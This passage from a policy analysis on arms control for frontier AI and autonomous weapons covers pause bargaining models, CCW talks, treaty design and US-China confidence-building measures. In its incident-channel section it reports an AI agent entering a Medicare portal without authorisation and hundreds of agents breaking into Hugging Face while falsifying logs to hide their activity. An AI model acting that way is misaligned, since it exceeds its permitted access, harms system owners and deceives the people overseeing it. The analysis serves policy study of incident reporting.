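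| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | never |

Halving the cost of monitoring cuts the critical window to 3.45 months. The 31.8 in that row is where the model stops applying, not where cooperation breaks down. At that point, the leader would restart on schedule after the planned 36-month pause, before a cheating follower could catch up.

The last row shows the risk for rivals that are nearly equal. A follower with the same computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would need only 4.4 months to catch up. No agreement could begin at the baseline cost of monitoring, but one could at half that cost.

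### How far to trust the dates

Gan does not present month 18.9 as a forecast. He writes that there is no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control, and he chose the monitoring cost for illustration. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, not measurements of China or any other country.

The assumed risks matter just as much. Elsewhere in the same paper, Gan simulates a more dangerous race, with an 80% chance of catastrophe against 2.3% for a 36-month pause. If he uses those figures in the bargaining model, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart the race, so its threat to restart is not credible. The agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the gains from pausing are so small that the agreement can hold only for the first few days.

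The most debatable assumption is that a breach becomes decisive once the follower passes the paused leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader. But if the leader stays paused for all 36 months and then restarts, it is still the first to build AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. The follower's shrinking catch-up time therefore threatens the agreement if a temporary lead is decisive, for example because a state could use it in a cyberattack, but not if only that final milestone matters.

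The model also leaves out false alarms, which could restart a race by mistake, and the military secrets that inspections might expose. It takes the growth of computing power as given, but governments could limit new chips as part of the pause, which would probably slow that growth and lengthen the response window. Even if both conditions hold, the countries could still race, because each will race if it expects the other to.

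If the means of cheating accumulate while an agreement is in force, the time to respond shrinks, and a detection standard that was adequate at the start can become too slow. In Gan's example, finding a breach ten months after it began would be soon enough if it began on the first day of the pause, but too late if it began a year in. This mechanism is more reliable than the dates.

All of this concerns a pause on frontier AI, but the CCW's experts are discussing autonomous weapons. A ban on those would need different estimates of what a state would gain by cheating and how fast its rival could respond.

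### Which failures affect rules on human control?

Calculations based on doubling times and compute thresholds apply only to rules with numerical limits, such as a cap on training computation or on the size of an unmonitored cluster. A more efficient training method or a longer time horizon does not weaken a treaty requirement that a person control every decision to use force.

The meaning of "control" can still change in practice while a treaty's wording stays the same. An officer who reviews ten proposed targets an hour has six minutes for each. If a software update raises the number to 120 an hour, the officer has 30 seconds for each. The officer still approves each one, so the state complies with a treaty that requires only human approval, but the officer may no longer be able to judge the targets. Drafters could prevent this by requiring enough time and information for a real decision.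 That wording would last longer than a fixed number of seconds, though governments would argue over what it requires.

At the experts' talks early this year, one delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems and those that do not allow meaningful human control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Some participants also wanted to restore earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability, which had dropped out of the draft. A duty of reliability would give commanders firmer grounds for trusting a weapon, but it would require new evidence whenever engineers replaced the model inside. Evidence of compliance would therefore go out of date faster than under a plain duty of human control.

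Verification is the hardest problem for either kind of duty. Inspectors can count chips or measure a data centre's electricity use, but a state could remove the human step with a software update after they leave.

A shrinking response window probably matters less here than for a pause on frontier AI. If a state secretly removed the human step from its weapons, a rival with similar weapons could do the same with its own software update, without months of research. The danger would be greatest in the first hours of a surprise attack, so a model with a timescale of months is a poor guide to it.

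## Is speed the real obstacle?

States have not agreed on the proposed limits on autonomous weapons, so those limits cannot yet have fallen behind the technology. A simpler explanation for the delay is that some powerful states do not want them. If so, annual review conferences would only give Russia and the United States more chances to object.

*Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* ("No will, no control"), an April 2026 article in the German magazine IPG-Journal, makes this case. It argues that many people once doubted nuclear inspections too, but the United States and Russia made them work through decades of talks and by opening only part of their arsenals. This is its reply to sceptics who say inspectors cannot check software the way they count missiles. The article also argues that technical openness achieves little without trust. In 2018 the Chinese company Huawei accepted checks by British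 security agencies and offered its source code for inspection in Brussels, but many European countries still rejected its 5G equipment.

The Huawei example is weaker than it looks, because some governments may have had technical reasons to refuse the equipment. The British board overseeing those checks reported in 2018 that it could give only limited assurance about the equipment's security.

According to the article, the biggest problem is the lack of consensus on which uses of AI are unacceptable. It compares the present to the years before 1945, when nobody knew what form a disruptive technology would take. States have a reason to wait when they do not know what they would be giving up, and rapid change prolongs that uncertainty. So even on the article's account, the speed of the technology may explain some of the lack of political will.

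### The end of New START

New START, a 2010 treaty, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. The treaty is good evidence that arms control can fail even when the technology changes slowly. The United States has kept its Minuteman III missile in service since 1970. The two countries also had a joint commission that could change the treaty's technical details without another ratification.

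Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, which the German foreign ministry considers a breach of the treaty. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time since 1972, no agreement effectively limits the two largest nuclear arsenals, according to *Warum moderne Industriestaaten nur im Frieden überlebensfähig sind*.

Presidents Obama and Medvedev intended New START as a stopgap while their governments negotiated much deeper cuts, according to a German briefing by the anti-nuclear campaign ICAN (2026). The treaty was in force for fifteen years, the length of three CCW review cycles, but the deeper cuts never came. A shortage of time is therefore a poor explanation for the failure to agree on them.

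New START's time limit did matter at the end. The treaty had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the parties used in 2021, so they could not simply extend it again in 2026. But an unlimited term might not have saved it, since the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had no end date and collapsed in 2019.

The longer record also fits the political explanation. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and counted 17 new ones with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Treaty procedures hardly changed between those decades, while relations between Washington and Moscow got much worse. The count is suggestive at best, because it comes from a two-day research event and does not account for how many weapons were left to regulate.

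### Does existing law already cover autonomous weapons?

The United States has long argued at the CCW that international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, and that states mainly need guidance on applying it. Whatever the weapon, an attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. These duties have an advantage over a rule tied to a technical description because they do not go out of date when a company releases a new model.

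However, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that states have sometimes agreed on rules for specific weapons even though the law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary injury. In the CCW, they banned blinding lasers and weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, and the United States eventually accepted both bans. A specific ban makes a violation easier to recognise. Under the general duties alone, each government judges its own autonomous weapons in legal reviews that it does not have to publish.

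More frequent conferences would not settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether they need a new rule at all. Evidence of how the weapons behave in war might change some minds.

### Treaties that states concluded quickly

Four agreements are the usual examples of fast arms control. The dates start when states began the final round of work.

| Agreement | Final round began | Signature | Entry into force | Earlier work | Who stayed outside |
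|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 15 July 1963 | 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 | Formal talks from October 1958 | China, France |
| CCW protocol on blinding lasers | Early 1994 | Adopted 13 October 1995; no signature needed | 30 July 1998 | Swedish and Swiss proposal in 1986, expert meetings from 1989 | The United States until 2009 |
| Mine Ban Convention | October 1996 | 3 December 1997 | 1 March 1999 | Civil-society campaign from 1992, CCW talks that produced weaker rules in May 1996 | China, India, Pakistan, Russia, the United States and others |
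| Convention on Cluster Munitions | February 2007 | 3 December 2008 | 1 August 2010 | Proposals from 1974, CCW talks that failed in November 2006 | China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, the United States and others |

In 1963, the test ban took 87 days from the opening of the Moscow talks to entry into force, after nearly five years of failure. Underground tests had been the main difficulty, because they required inspections. The number of yearly inspections each side proposed was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and Daley notes that technical experts did not set it. The governments, shaken by the Cuban missile crisis the previous autumn, reached agreement without any sudden improvement in seismology, by leaving underground tests out and banning the rest. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

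The laser protocol moved quickly once the Pentagon renounced blinding lasers in September 1995, weeks before the conference adopted the text. Armed forces gave up little, because they can still use "dazzlers", lasers that blind an enemy temporarily. CNAS concludes that a weapon's military value matters most in whether states want to control it. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, but states have gone much further in giving up chemical weapons, which are less useful to them.

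Supporters of the mine and cluster-munition bans moved quickly by negotiating without the governments that opposed them. In all four cases, negotiators dropped the most disputed activity, won over a reluctant power or went ahead without it. The CCW's experts have done none of these on autonomous weapons, which have high military value, and governments that oppose limits can block a decision.

Counting only the final rounds of negotiation also leaves out years of preparation. The laser protocol took about twelve years from the first proposal to entry into force, even though it covered one narrow type of weapon. Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons is slow, but less unusual than a comparison with the test ban suggests.

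### Rules that need little revision

Drafters can avoid some of the problems caused by fast-changing technology by writing rules about purpose or conduct. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention both do this through the general-purpose criterion. Under the chemical convention, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

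The criterion covers substances that the drafters had never heard of. The Novichok agent used in the Salisbury attack was not yet on the convention's lists, but its use as a weapon was already illegal. The later listing brought such agents under the rules on declarations and inspections. The biological convention likewise covers engineered organisms without amendment, although states concluded it in 1972, a year before the experiments in engineering bacterial DNA that founded modern biotechnology.

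A ban that depends on purpose is weak because inspectors cannot see purpose. A laboratory can use much of the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme while it belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, as President Yeltsin admitted in 1992. The convention has no inspectorate, and an attempt to add verification failed in 2001.

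States can also argue for years about what counts as a permitted purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows some toxic chemicals for law enforcement. In October 2002, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. The parties disagreed over whether the exemption covered such chemicals until December 2021, when a majority voted that it did not cover using them as aerosols. They did not have to revise the treaty's text, but they took 19 years to settle its meaning, longer than the CCW has spent on autonomous weapons.

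A duty of human control would work best for decisions that are rare and clear. In 2024 the United States and China affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) recounts. The statement has no means of verification, but it plainly means that a person must give the order, and better AI models do not change that.

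The same words are much less clear for an autonomous weapon. Suppose an operator launches a drone to attack any tank it finds within a ten-kilometre square over the next two hours. One government could argue that the operator controlled the decision by choosing the area, the time and the type of target. Another could argue that the machine made it, because the operator did not know which tank it would hit, or whether a school bus would be next to it. Both could sign a treaty requiring human control without changing what they do. The United States accepted the phrase for nuclear weapons but objected to it this year for autonomous ones.

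Drafters could add limits on area and duration, but might have to revise the numbers as weapons became faster. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be simpler. CNAS finds that simple rules with an obvious line, such as "no gas", tend to last better because each side knows what to expect from the other.

### Treaties that states can update

Where a treaty does need numbers or lists, states can agree in advance on a quicker way to change them.

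| Procedure | What states can change | How they decide | Can one state opt out? | Time from decision to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment under the Montreal Protocol | Limits and deadlines for substances it already covers | Consensus, or a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries | No | Six months from formal notice |
| Technical change to the Chemical Weapons Convention's annexes | Administrative and technical details, including lists of chemicals | The Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days; it passes unless a party objects in the next 90, in which case the annual conference decides | No | Normally 180 days from notice of approval |
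| Tacit acceptance under the 1974 maritime safety convention (SOLAS) | Most technical rules for ships | A two-thirds vote, after which silence counts as consent | Yes, by objecting | Usually 18 to 30 months |

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows how much time such a procedure can save. In June 1990 the parties adopted faster cuts to the chemicals already covered and an amendment that added new ones. The faster cuts took effect after eight months, while the amendment, which needed ratification, took 25 months. The parties must review the science at least every four years, only slightly more often than the CCW holds review conferences. The main difference is that they can change their obligations afterwards.

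Maritime governments adopted tacit acceptance after several amendments to the 1960 safety convention never took effect. Each amendment had needed active acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and too few governments responded. Now an amendment takes effect unless it is opposed by more than a third of the parties, or by parties that together have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. After the September 2001 attacks, governments adopted a security code for ships and ports in December 2002, and it took effect in July 2004.

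These procedures are slow compared with AI, but they could keep a numerical limit usable. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, it will roughly halve in eight months. Drafters could allow for that by setting the new limit at half the level they want today.

An update procedure depends on agreement among a treaty's parties and cannot create it. The parties to the Montreal Protocol gave up their individual vetoes over its timetables because they already wanted to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. The CCW's parties could write a similar procedure into a protocol on autonomous weapons, but they would first have to adopt the protocol by consensus.

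### How would an AI agreement end?

Governments may also hesitate to accept limits on AI if they cannot see how the limits would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, New START and the Paris Agreement. None sets specific criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their rules on ending obligations mostly cover how a dissatisfied state can leave.

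Finke's example is an agreement between the NATO countries and China to cap training computation. It would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for safely raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

Finke's proposal reverses the order states followed on ozone. They promised research in the 1985 Vienna Convention and set binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would impose limits at once and leave the conditions for relaxing them until later, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned.

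A state could withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. He is concerned that a country outside the agreement could obtain enough chips to catch up and start building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time the data centre was finished. If construction became faster, four months would be too long. Four months is already fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods across 86 agreements in an earlier study, though New START required only three.

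The fixed term is the more doubtful part. Finke acknowledges that companies expecting the limits to lapse could spend the last years preparing to race. The design also shares a weakness with New START. The limits end unless the parties agree to continue, so one major power could end them by refusing. Keeping the limits until everyone agreed to relax them would avoid this, but Finke expects governments to prefer agreements they can leave, so fewer states might sign.

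### Could willing states leave the CCW?

Wan and colleagues recommend a separate treaty on autonomous weapons, modelled on the Oslo Process that produced the cluster-munition ban. They say that, unlike in the CCW, states in the Oslo Process committed to a shared goal before negotiating, worked to a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included civil-society groups alongside governments.

Enough states probably support a treaty to try negotiating one outside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports 98 supporters midway through the November conference, compared with the 107 states that adopted the cluster-munition convention. A coalition that started in February 2027 and matched the Oslo Process's pace would have a treaty in force in August 2030, about eleven months before the earliest date the CCW's record suggests. At the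 mine ban's pace, the treaty would be in force in July 2029. More importantly, Russia could not block the text.

But Russia would not have to obey such a ban either. CNAS quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who warns that it is hard to call a ban successful if the states that make or use the weapon stay out. Both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war. Wan and colleagues argue that the ban on these weapons still damages the reputation of governments that use them, and that standards tend to spread.

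Recent events make that harder to believe about states that feel threatened. Lithuania left the cluster-munition convention in March 2025, citing Russia's use of the weapons. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the mine ban between December 2025 and February 2026. Autonomous weapons could be even harder to give up, because they can replace soldiers and keep working when jamming cuts their radio links.

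A coalition treaty can also make it harder to reach a weaker agreement with the major powers. In 2011, the CCW's parties considered a protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. The United States supported it. About fifty states objected that it would undermine the stronger ban many of them had already joined, and the talks collapsed. Supporters of the ban kept a clear standard but lost a chance to put at least some legal limits on countries with large stockpiles.

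In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, warns against treating a binding treaty as the only worthwhile result. Blanchard reports that some policymakers favour smaller steps, such as political declarations or guidance on existing law, which could lead to binding rules later. Others fear that modest steps would use up the opportunity for stronger ones.

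A coalition treaty without the major powers would do little to restrain the United States and Russia, but it could help stop autonomous weapons that target people from becoming normal among the many states that don't yet have them. Supporters could draft a text outside the CCW now without having to leave it, and keep working there until 2028.

### How much of the delay is political?

Supporters of the mine ban agreed on a text just under a year after committing themselves, and the Oslo Process took 15 months. Autonomous weapons are harder to define, so three to five years for learning and drafting would be reasonable. The CCW's short annual sessions, the cancelled meeting in 2017 and the pandemic might account for another one or two. Political disagreement would then account for the remaining six to nine of the thirteen years since 2013, or about half to two-thirds. These are rough judgements,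 but a faster calendar would look like the main remedy only if the political share were much smaller.

Russia and the United States oppose new rules, so neither is bound by any. Under the consensus rule, their opposition also stops the states that want rules from adopting them. With voting instead of consensus, those states could perhaps have had a treaty by the early 2020s.

Procedure matters more after adoption. The CCW's earlier protocols took years to enter into force even though no one was blocking them. The pace of technology matters most for numerical limits on frontier AI, which can become ineffective even while every party still supports them.

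Delay can also reduce political will, because a weapon is harder to give up once armed forces depend on it. In 2013 autonomous weapons were mostly a future concern, and now armed forces are buying them in large numbers. A quicker process might have reached some governments before they had much to lose, but it would still have needed Russia's consent.

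## Which confidence-building measures need no treaty?

States and AI companies could start the main measures proposed for AI within about a year, because none needs ratification. Some have already begun. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and companies such as Anthropic publish documents on how they test their models. Rival governments have used similar measures since 1963, including during two wars in the Middle East, but there is much less evidence that they prevented a disaster.

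The proposals overlap a good deal. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre published an early list in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). Shoker and colleagues (2023) reported on a workshop, hosted by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, where participants recommended measures including crisis hotlines, shared incident reports and published model documentation. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, wrote the most specific list for Washington and Beijing in reply to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. He and Sisson take part in an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

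| Measure | What the parties exchange | Who acts | Possible start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Warnings about AI accidents and intrusions | Governments, using reports from companies | Weeks after each side names its contacts |
| Rules for encounters | Signals and expected behaviour when unmanned craft meet | Navies and air forces | About a year |
| Testing exchange | Test methods, without code | Defence ministries, safety institutes, companies | The next round of US-China talks |
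| Model documentation | A model's abilities, tests and known risks | AI companies | Already under way |
| Exercises | Advance notice and lessons learned | Armed forces, or independent experts | A few months for a tabletop game |
| Limits on AI in nuclear command | Promises about human decisions | Heads of government | Begun in 2024 |

The start dates are rough estimates, based mostly on how long similar steps have taken.

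### How well did earlier measures work?

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, official messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to arrive. The two governments agreed on a direct line on 20 June 1963 and opened it 71 days later. Puscas writes in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, that the line carried written messages over a telegraph cable, with a radio circuit as a second route.

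The American and Soviet governments used the Washington-Moscow hotline during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that US aircraft flying towards the area were going to investigate. His message gave Soviet leaders a harmless explanation for the flights, but nobody can know what they would have done without it. In October 1973, the United States raised the alert level of its nuclear forces even though the hotline was working.

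In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in the State Department and the Soviet defence ministry. The centres mostly handle routine notices, such as those that arms-control treaties require, and carried more than 25,000 under New START alone. That volume is good evidence that the staff kept the channel working, but it doesn't measure how many crises they averted.

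The centres' work expanded in 2013 to cover cyber incidents. War on the Rocks reports that President Obama used the hotline on 31 October 2016 to warn President Putin about interference in the US election. Much of the interference had already happened by then, and it is hard to tell whether the warning led Putin to hold anything back.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement more plausibly prevented harm. US and Soviet warships had been colliding and simulating attacks on each other. The agreement barred simulated attacks, set signals for ships operating close together and led to yearly meetings between the two navies. American officers reported fewer dangerous encounters afterwards. But the governments signed it on 25 May, the day before they signed their first agreements limiting nuclear forces, so better relations may explain some of the improvement. It also didn't stop deliberate contact,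 as in February 1988, when two Soviet warships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea.

In the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, 35 states agreed to notify each other voluntarily of major military exercises in Europe. The Vienna Document of 1990 added yearly exchanges of military data and on-site inspections, and states last revised it in 2011. The document did not prevent Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In February 2022, Ukraine used its procedure to ask Russia to explain its military build-up, and Russia did not answer within the 48 hours allowed. In 2023, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces.

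War on the Rocks argues that a departure from expected behaviour can give early warning even when a confidence-building measure fails to restrain anyone. Russia's silence in 2022 fits that argument, though it probably added little warning, because the United States had been warning publicly of an invasion for weeks.

Participation can be poor even in quiet times. In 1986 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to file annual declarations on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The share of parties filing one did not pass half until the early 2020s. The Soviet Union filed declarations from 1987 while hiding the weapons programme that Yeltsin later admitted, so a filed declaration is not evidence that a government told the truth.

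### The US-China incident channel

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he kept chip export controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry described Bessent's meeting with Vice Premier He Lifeng as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade talks (CCTV News, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping approved the alert channel and a continuing dialogue days later, and that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November.

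The leaders left nearly all the details for later. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House gave no date for opening the channel and did not say which incidents would justify using it. If the governments worked as fast as Washington and Moscow did on their 1963 hotline, the channel would open in early December.

On 10 November Bessent told a US audience that the United States and China were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the governments had set the next round for 27 November, while Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave the date as 24 November. It is unclear whether the delegations met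 as planned or what they agreed.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

This is a weak commitment so far. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), has Xi calling for AI in general to remain under human control, a broader and vaguer aim. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have yet to decide which operations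 count as major and how much human involvement is enough. The US delegation to the CCW's expert group had objected to the term "human control" eight months earlier.

玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected the November round of US-China AI talks to discuss rules for the reporting channel, including which incidents the governments must report, how quickly, what they must share and what happens if they don't.

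### The Medicare portal and the missing 84 days

On 18 June 2026 an AI agent built by OpenAI entered an online portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August. The Australian government did not hear about it until 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

The 84 days include two delays. If OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 1 August, it had gone unnoticed for 44 days, and another 40 passed before the government knew. If OpenAI discovered it on 31 August, the delays were 74 and 10 days. Either way, detection took more than half the total time, and a reporting deadline would not have shortened that part.

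A reporting deadline could have shortened the rest of the delay. If a company had to tell its own government within 24 hours of suspecting that its system had entered a foreign network, and that government had another 24 hours to warn the country affected, Australia would have heard between 3 August and 2 September, or 8 to 38 days sooner. The warning would still have come at least 46 days after the intrusion. To suspect an intrusion sooner, companies would have to keep records of what their agents do and check those records regularly.

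Deciding what should trigger a report is harder than setting the deadline. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare intrusion clearly fits Triolo's description but might not fit Chan's.

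Triolo's version is better for a first warning, because the company can usually confirm that its agent entered a system long before anyone knows how much harm it did. But if the governments report every minor intrusion, their staff may start to ignore the messages. The governments could send technical staff a short notice of any confirmed intrusion into a government or critical system, and alert senior officials only if the harm is serious or the agent is still active. Sisson, who was also interviewed, wants both countries' leaders to be told quickly about incidents that affect nuclear command.

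A numerical trigger would be easy to evade. The Vienna Document requires a state to invite observers to exercises of 13,000 troops or more, and Russia declared 12,700 for its Zapad exercise in 2017. Western governments believed the true number was far higher. An AI company could similarly report one large intrusion as several small ones, each below the threshold.

A list of triggers can also go out of date. Sisson notes that governments have no accepted way to estimate the likelihood of any type of AI-driven military crisis, so they can't simply rank incidents by risk. They could instead start with the systems closest to military use. Sun Chenghao, another participant in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, warns that this could miss an immature technology that suddenly comes into use. He suggests covering mature systems first while watching newer ones, which would mean revising the list much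 more often than a treaty.

A channel limited to hacking would not cover incidents that involve no intrusion. This spring, while US forces were operating against Iran, Washington and Beijing came close to war over a false AI-generated intelligence report, according to War on the Rocks. A quick call may help most in such cases.

Each government must also name the office that will answer messages on the channel. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks who will staff each end. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes. Better staffing would not close the gap shown by the Medicare case, because a channel between the United States and China does not warn Australia. The United States would need a separate duty to inform other countries, or an international contact list.

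A useful first message would cover when the agent entered, which systems it reached, whether it is still active, how to recognise its traffic, and whether the company believes the intrusion was an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, notes that it is unclear how either country could assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The message could leave out the model's weights and the security flaw the agent used, since the recipient might exploit them. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

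The sender should also state how reliable its evidence is. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. An early report based on such logs could be wrong even if no one at the company lied.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack in that case ended on 13 July and the victim, Hugging Face, disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The channel should therefore also let a government ask whether an intrusion came from the other country's companies, with a deadline for the reply. The Vienna Document's 48-hour limit would be a sensible starting point.

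Triolo says these measures would first require both countries to have domestic rules that make the major AI companies report serious incidents to their own governments. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Under a 15-day limit, OpenAI's notice of 10 September would have been on time if the company had learned of the Medicare intrusion on or after 26 August. But the law's definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so the intrusion might not have counted as a critical safety incident.

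### Rules for encounters between autonomous systems

Armed forces already encounter each other's drones in disputed areas, and CNAS lists escalating incidents in the East and South China Seas, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz. A human crew can interpret an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but an autonomous craft follows its programming even when the situation has changed and its commander would want it to act differently.

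Horowitz and Scharre propose an agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Suppose two countries' unmanned boats approach each other head-on, each programmed to hold its course to show resolve. They will collide, though neither navy wanted a collision. If both navies had agreed that such boats turn right at 500 metres, each could program the turn without showing the other its code. The agreement could also include a light or radio signal to mark a craft that is operating by itself.

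Kahl suggests a stricter rule for peacetime, under which a person would have to authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters, such as one aircraft intercepting another. The rule would also cover craft that use AI. It would be much harder to check than the rule on turning, because crews can film how close a boat came but not who authorised a shot.

The United States and China could add such rules to an agreement they already have. In November 2014 they signed a memorandum on safe behaviour when their ships meet, and added an annex on aircraft about ten months later.

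The same memorandum is a reason for modest expectations. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of US aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023. Shared rules help crews who want to avoid an accident but do little when a government uses the risk of an accident to pressure a rival.

An opponent usually cannot tell an autonomous craft from a remotely piloted one. Kahl points out that drones and satellites that contain AI can look just like those that don't. A navy might therefore switch on the signal that marks a craft as autonomous only when it suited the navy. Rules that apply to every unmanned craft, however it is steered, would avoid that problem.

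### Sharing test methods and publishing model documents

If a defence ministry fears that its rival is skipping tests to field weapons sooner, it may cut its own tests to keep up, and the rival may then do the same. CNAS considers this a bigger danger than an arms race in the usual sense, because both sides could end up with weapons that neither has tested properly. Evidence that the other side still tests its weapons would remove one reason to skip tests.

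Kahl proposes that the two countries exchange their testing principles and methods, but not code, for AI in intelligence, command and weapons. A ministry could explain, for example, that it tests a targeting system in smoke and against decoys, and repeats the tests after every change of model. It would be unlikely to reveal the results, because a rival that learned the system fails in fog would know when to attack. Armed forces therefore often have the most reason to hide the details that would build the most confidence.

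The exchange could begin with definitions. In 2013 the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe agreed to share lists of their national terms for cyber security, as a step towards a common glossary, according to Puscas. American and Chinese experts have since written parallel glossaries on AI, and Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* is the American one. Without a shared definition of "test failure", the two sides could exchange figures that measure different things.

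Frontier AI companies can publish documentation on their models without negotiations. These documents usually describe what a model can do, how the company tested it and which risks remain, and a foreign government can read them on the day of release. Documentation is therefore the fastest of the measures and the only one that can keep pace with model releases.

It is also the easiest to make look good, because the company decides what to test and publish. Anthropic used the same kind of control when it cut key evidence from METR's report. A document written for the public version may be a poor guide to a military version with different tools and fewer restrictions.

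Governments could make such documents more dependable by requiring them under domestic law. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri argues that the next US-China talks should cover what developers must do before they release a system. The two countries could pass similar laws without a treaty, and each could then compare what the other's companies publish. But the United States would have to regulate its companies, and Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that he opposes any global regulation that would "control or stifle" AI.

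### Practising for a crisis

The cheapest exercise is a tabletop game in which officials from both countries respond to an invented incident. They might hear that an AI agent has shut down a port's computers and that each government suspects the other. The players would have to find the right contact, agree on a first message and decide how much to reveal. They might discover that nobody monitors the channel at night. Retired officials and academics could run a first game within months, and the Brookings-Tsinghua group would be an obvious host.

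Exercises with real equipment are much harder to arrange. A 1999 US law restricts contacts that could give China's armed forces useful knowledge of American operations, and China also has secrets to protect. Kahl therefore proposes a more modest step, in which each side would announce peacetime exercises that use AI, such as those with drone swarms, and later share the safety lessons.

Announcing military exercises in advance would make it less likely that one side mistakes an exercise for the start of an attack. Deciding which exercises to announce is the hard part, because observers can count troops and ships but cannot see whether software or pilots are coordinating fifty drones. A rule based on the number of unmanned craft in the air would be easier to check than one based on AI, though it would cover many exercises that pose no special risk.

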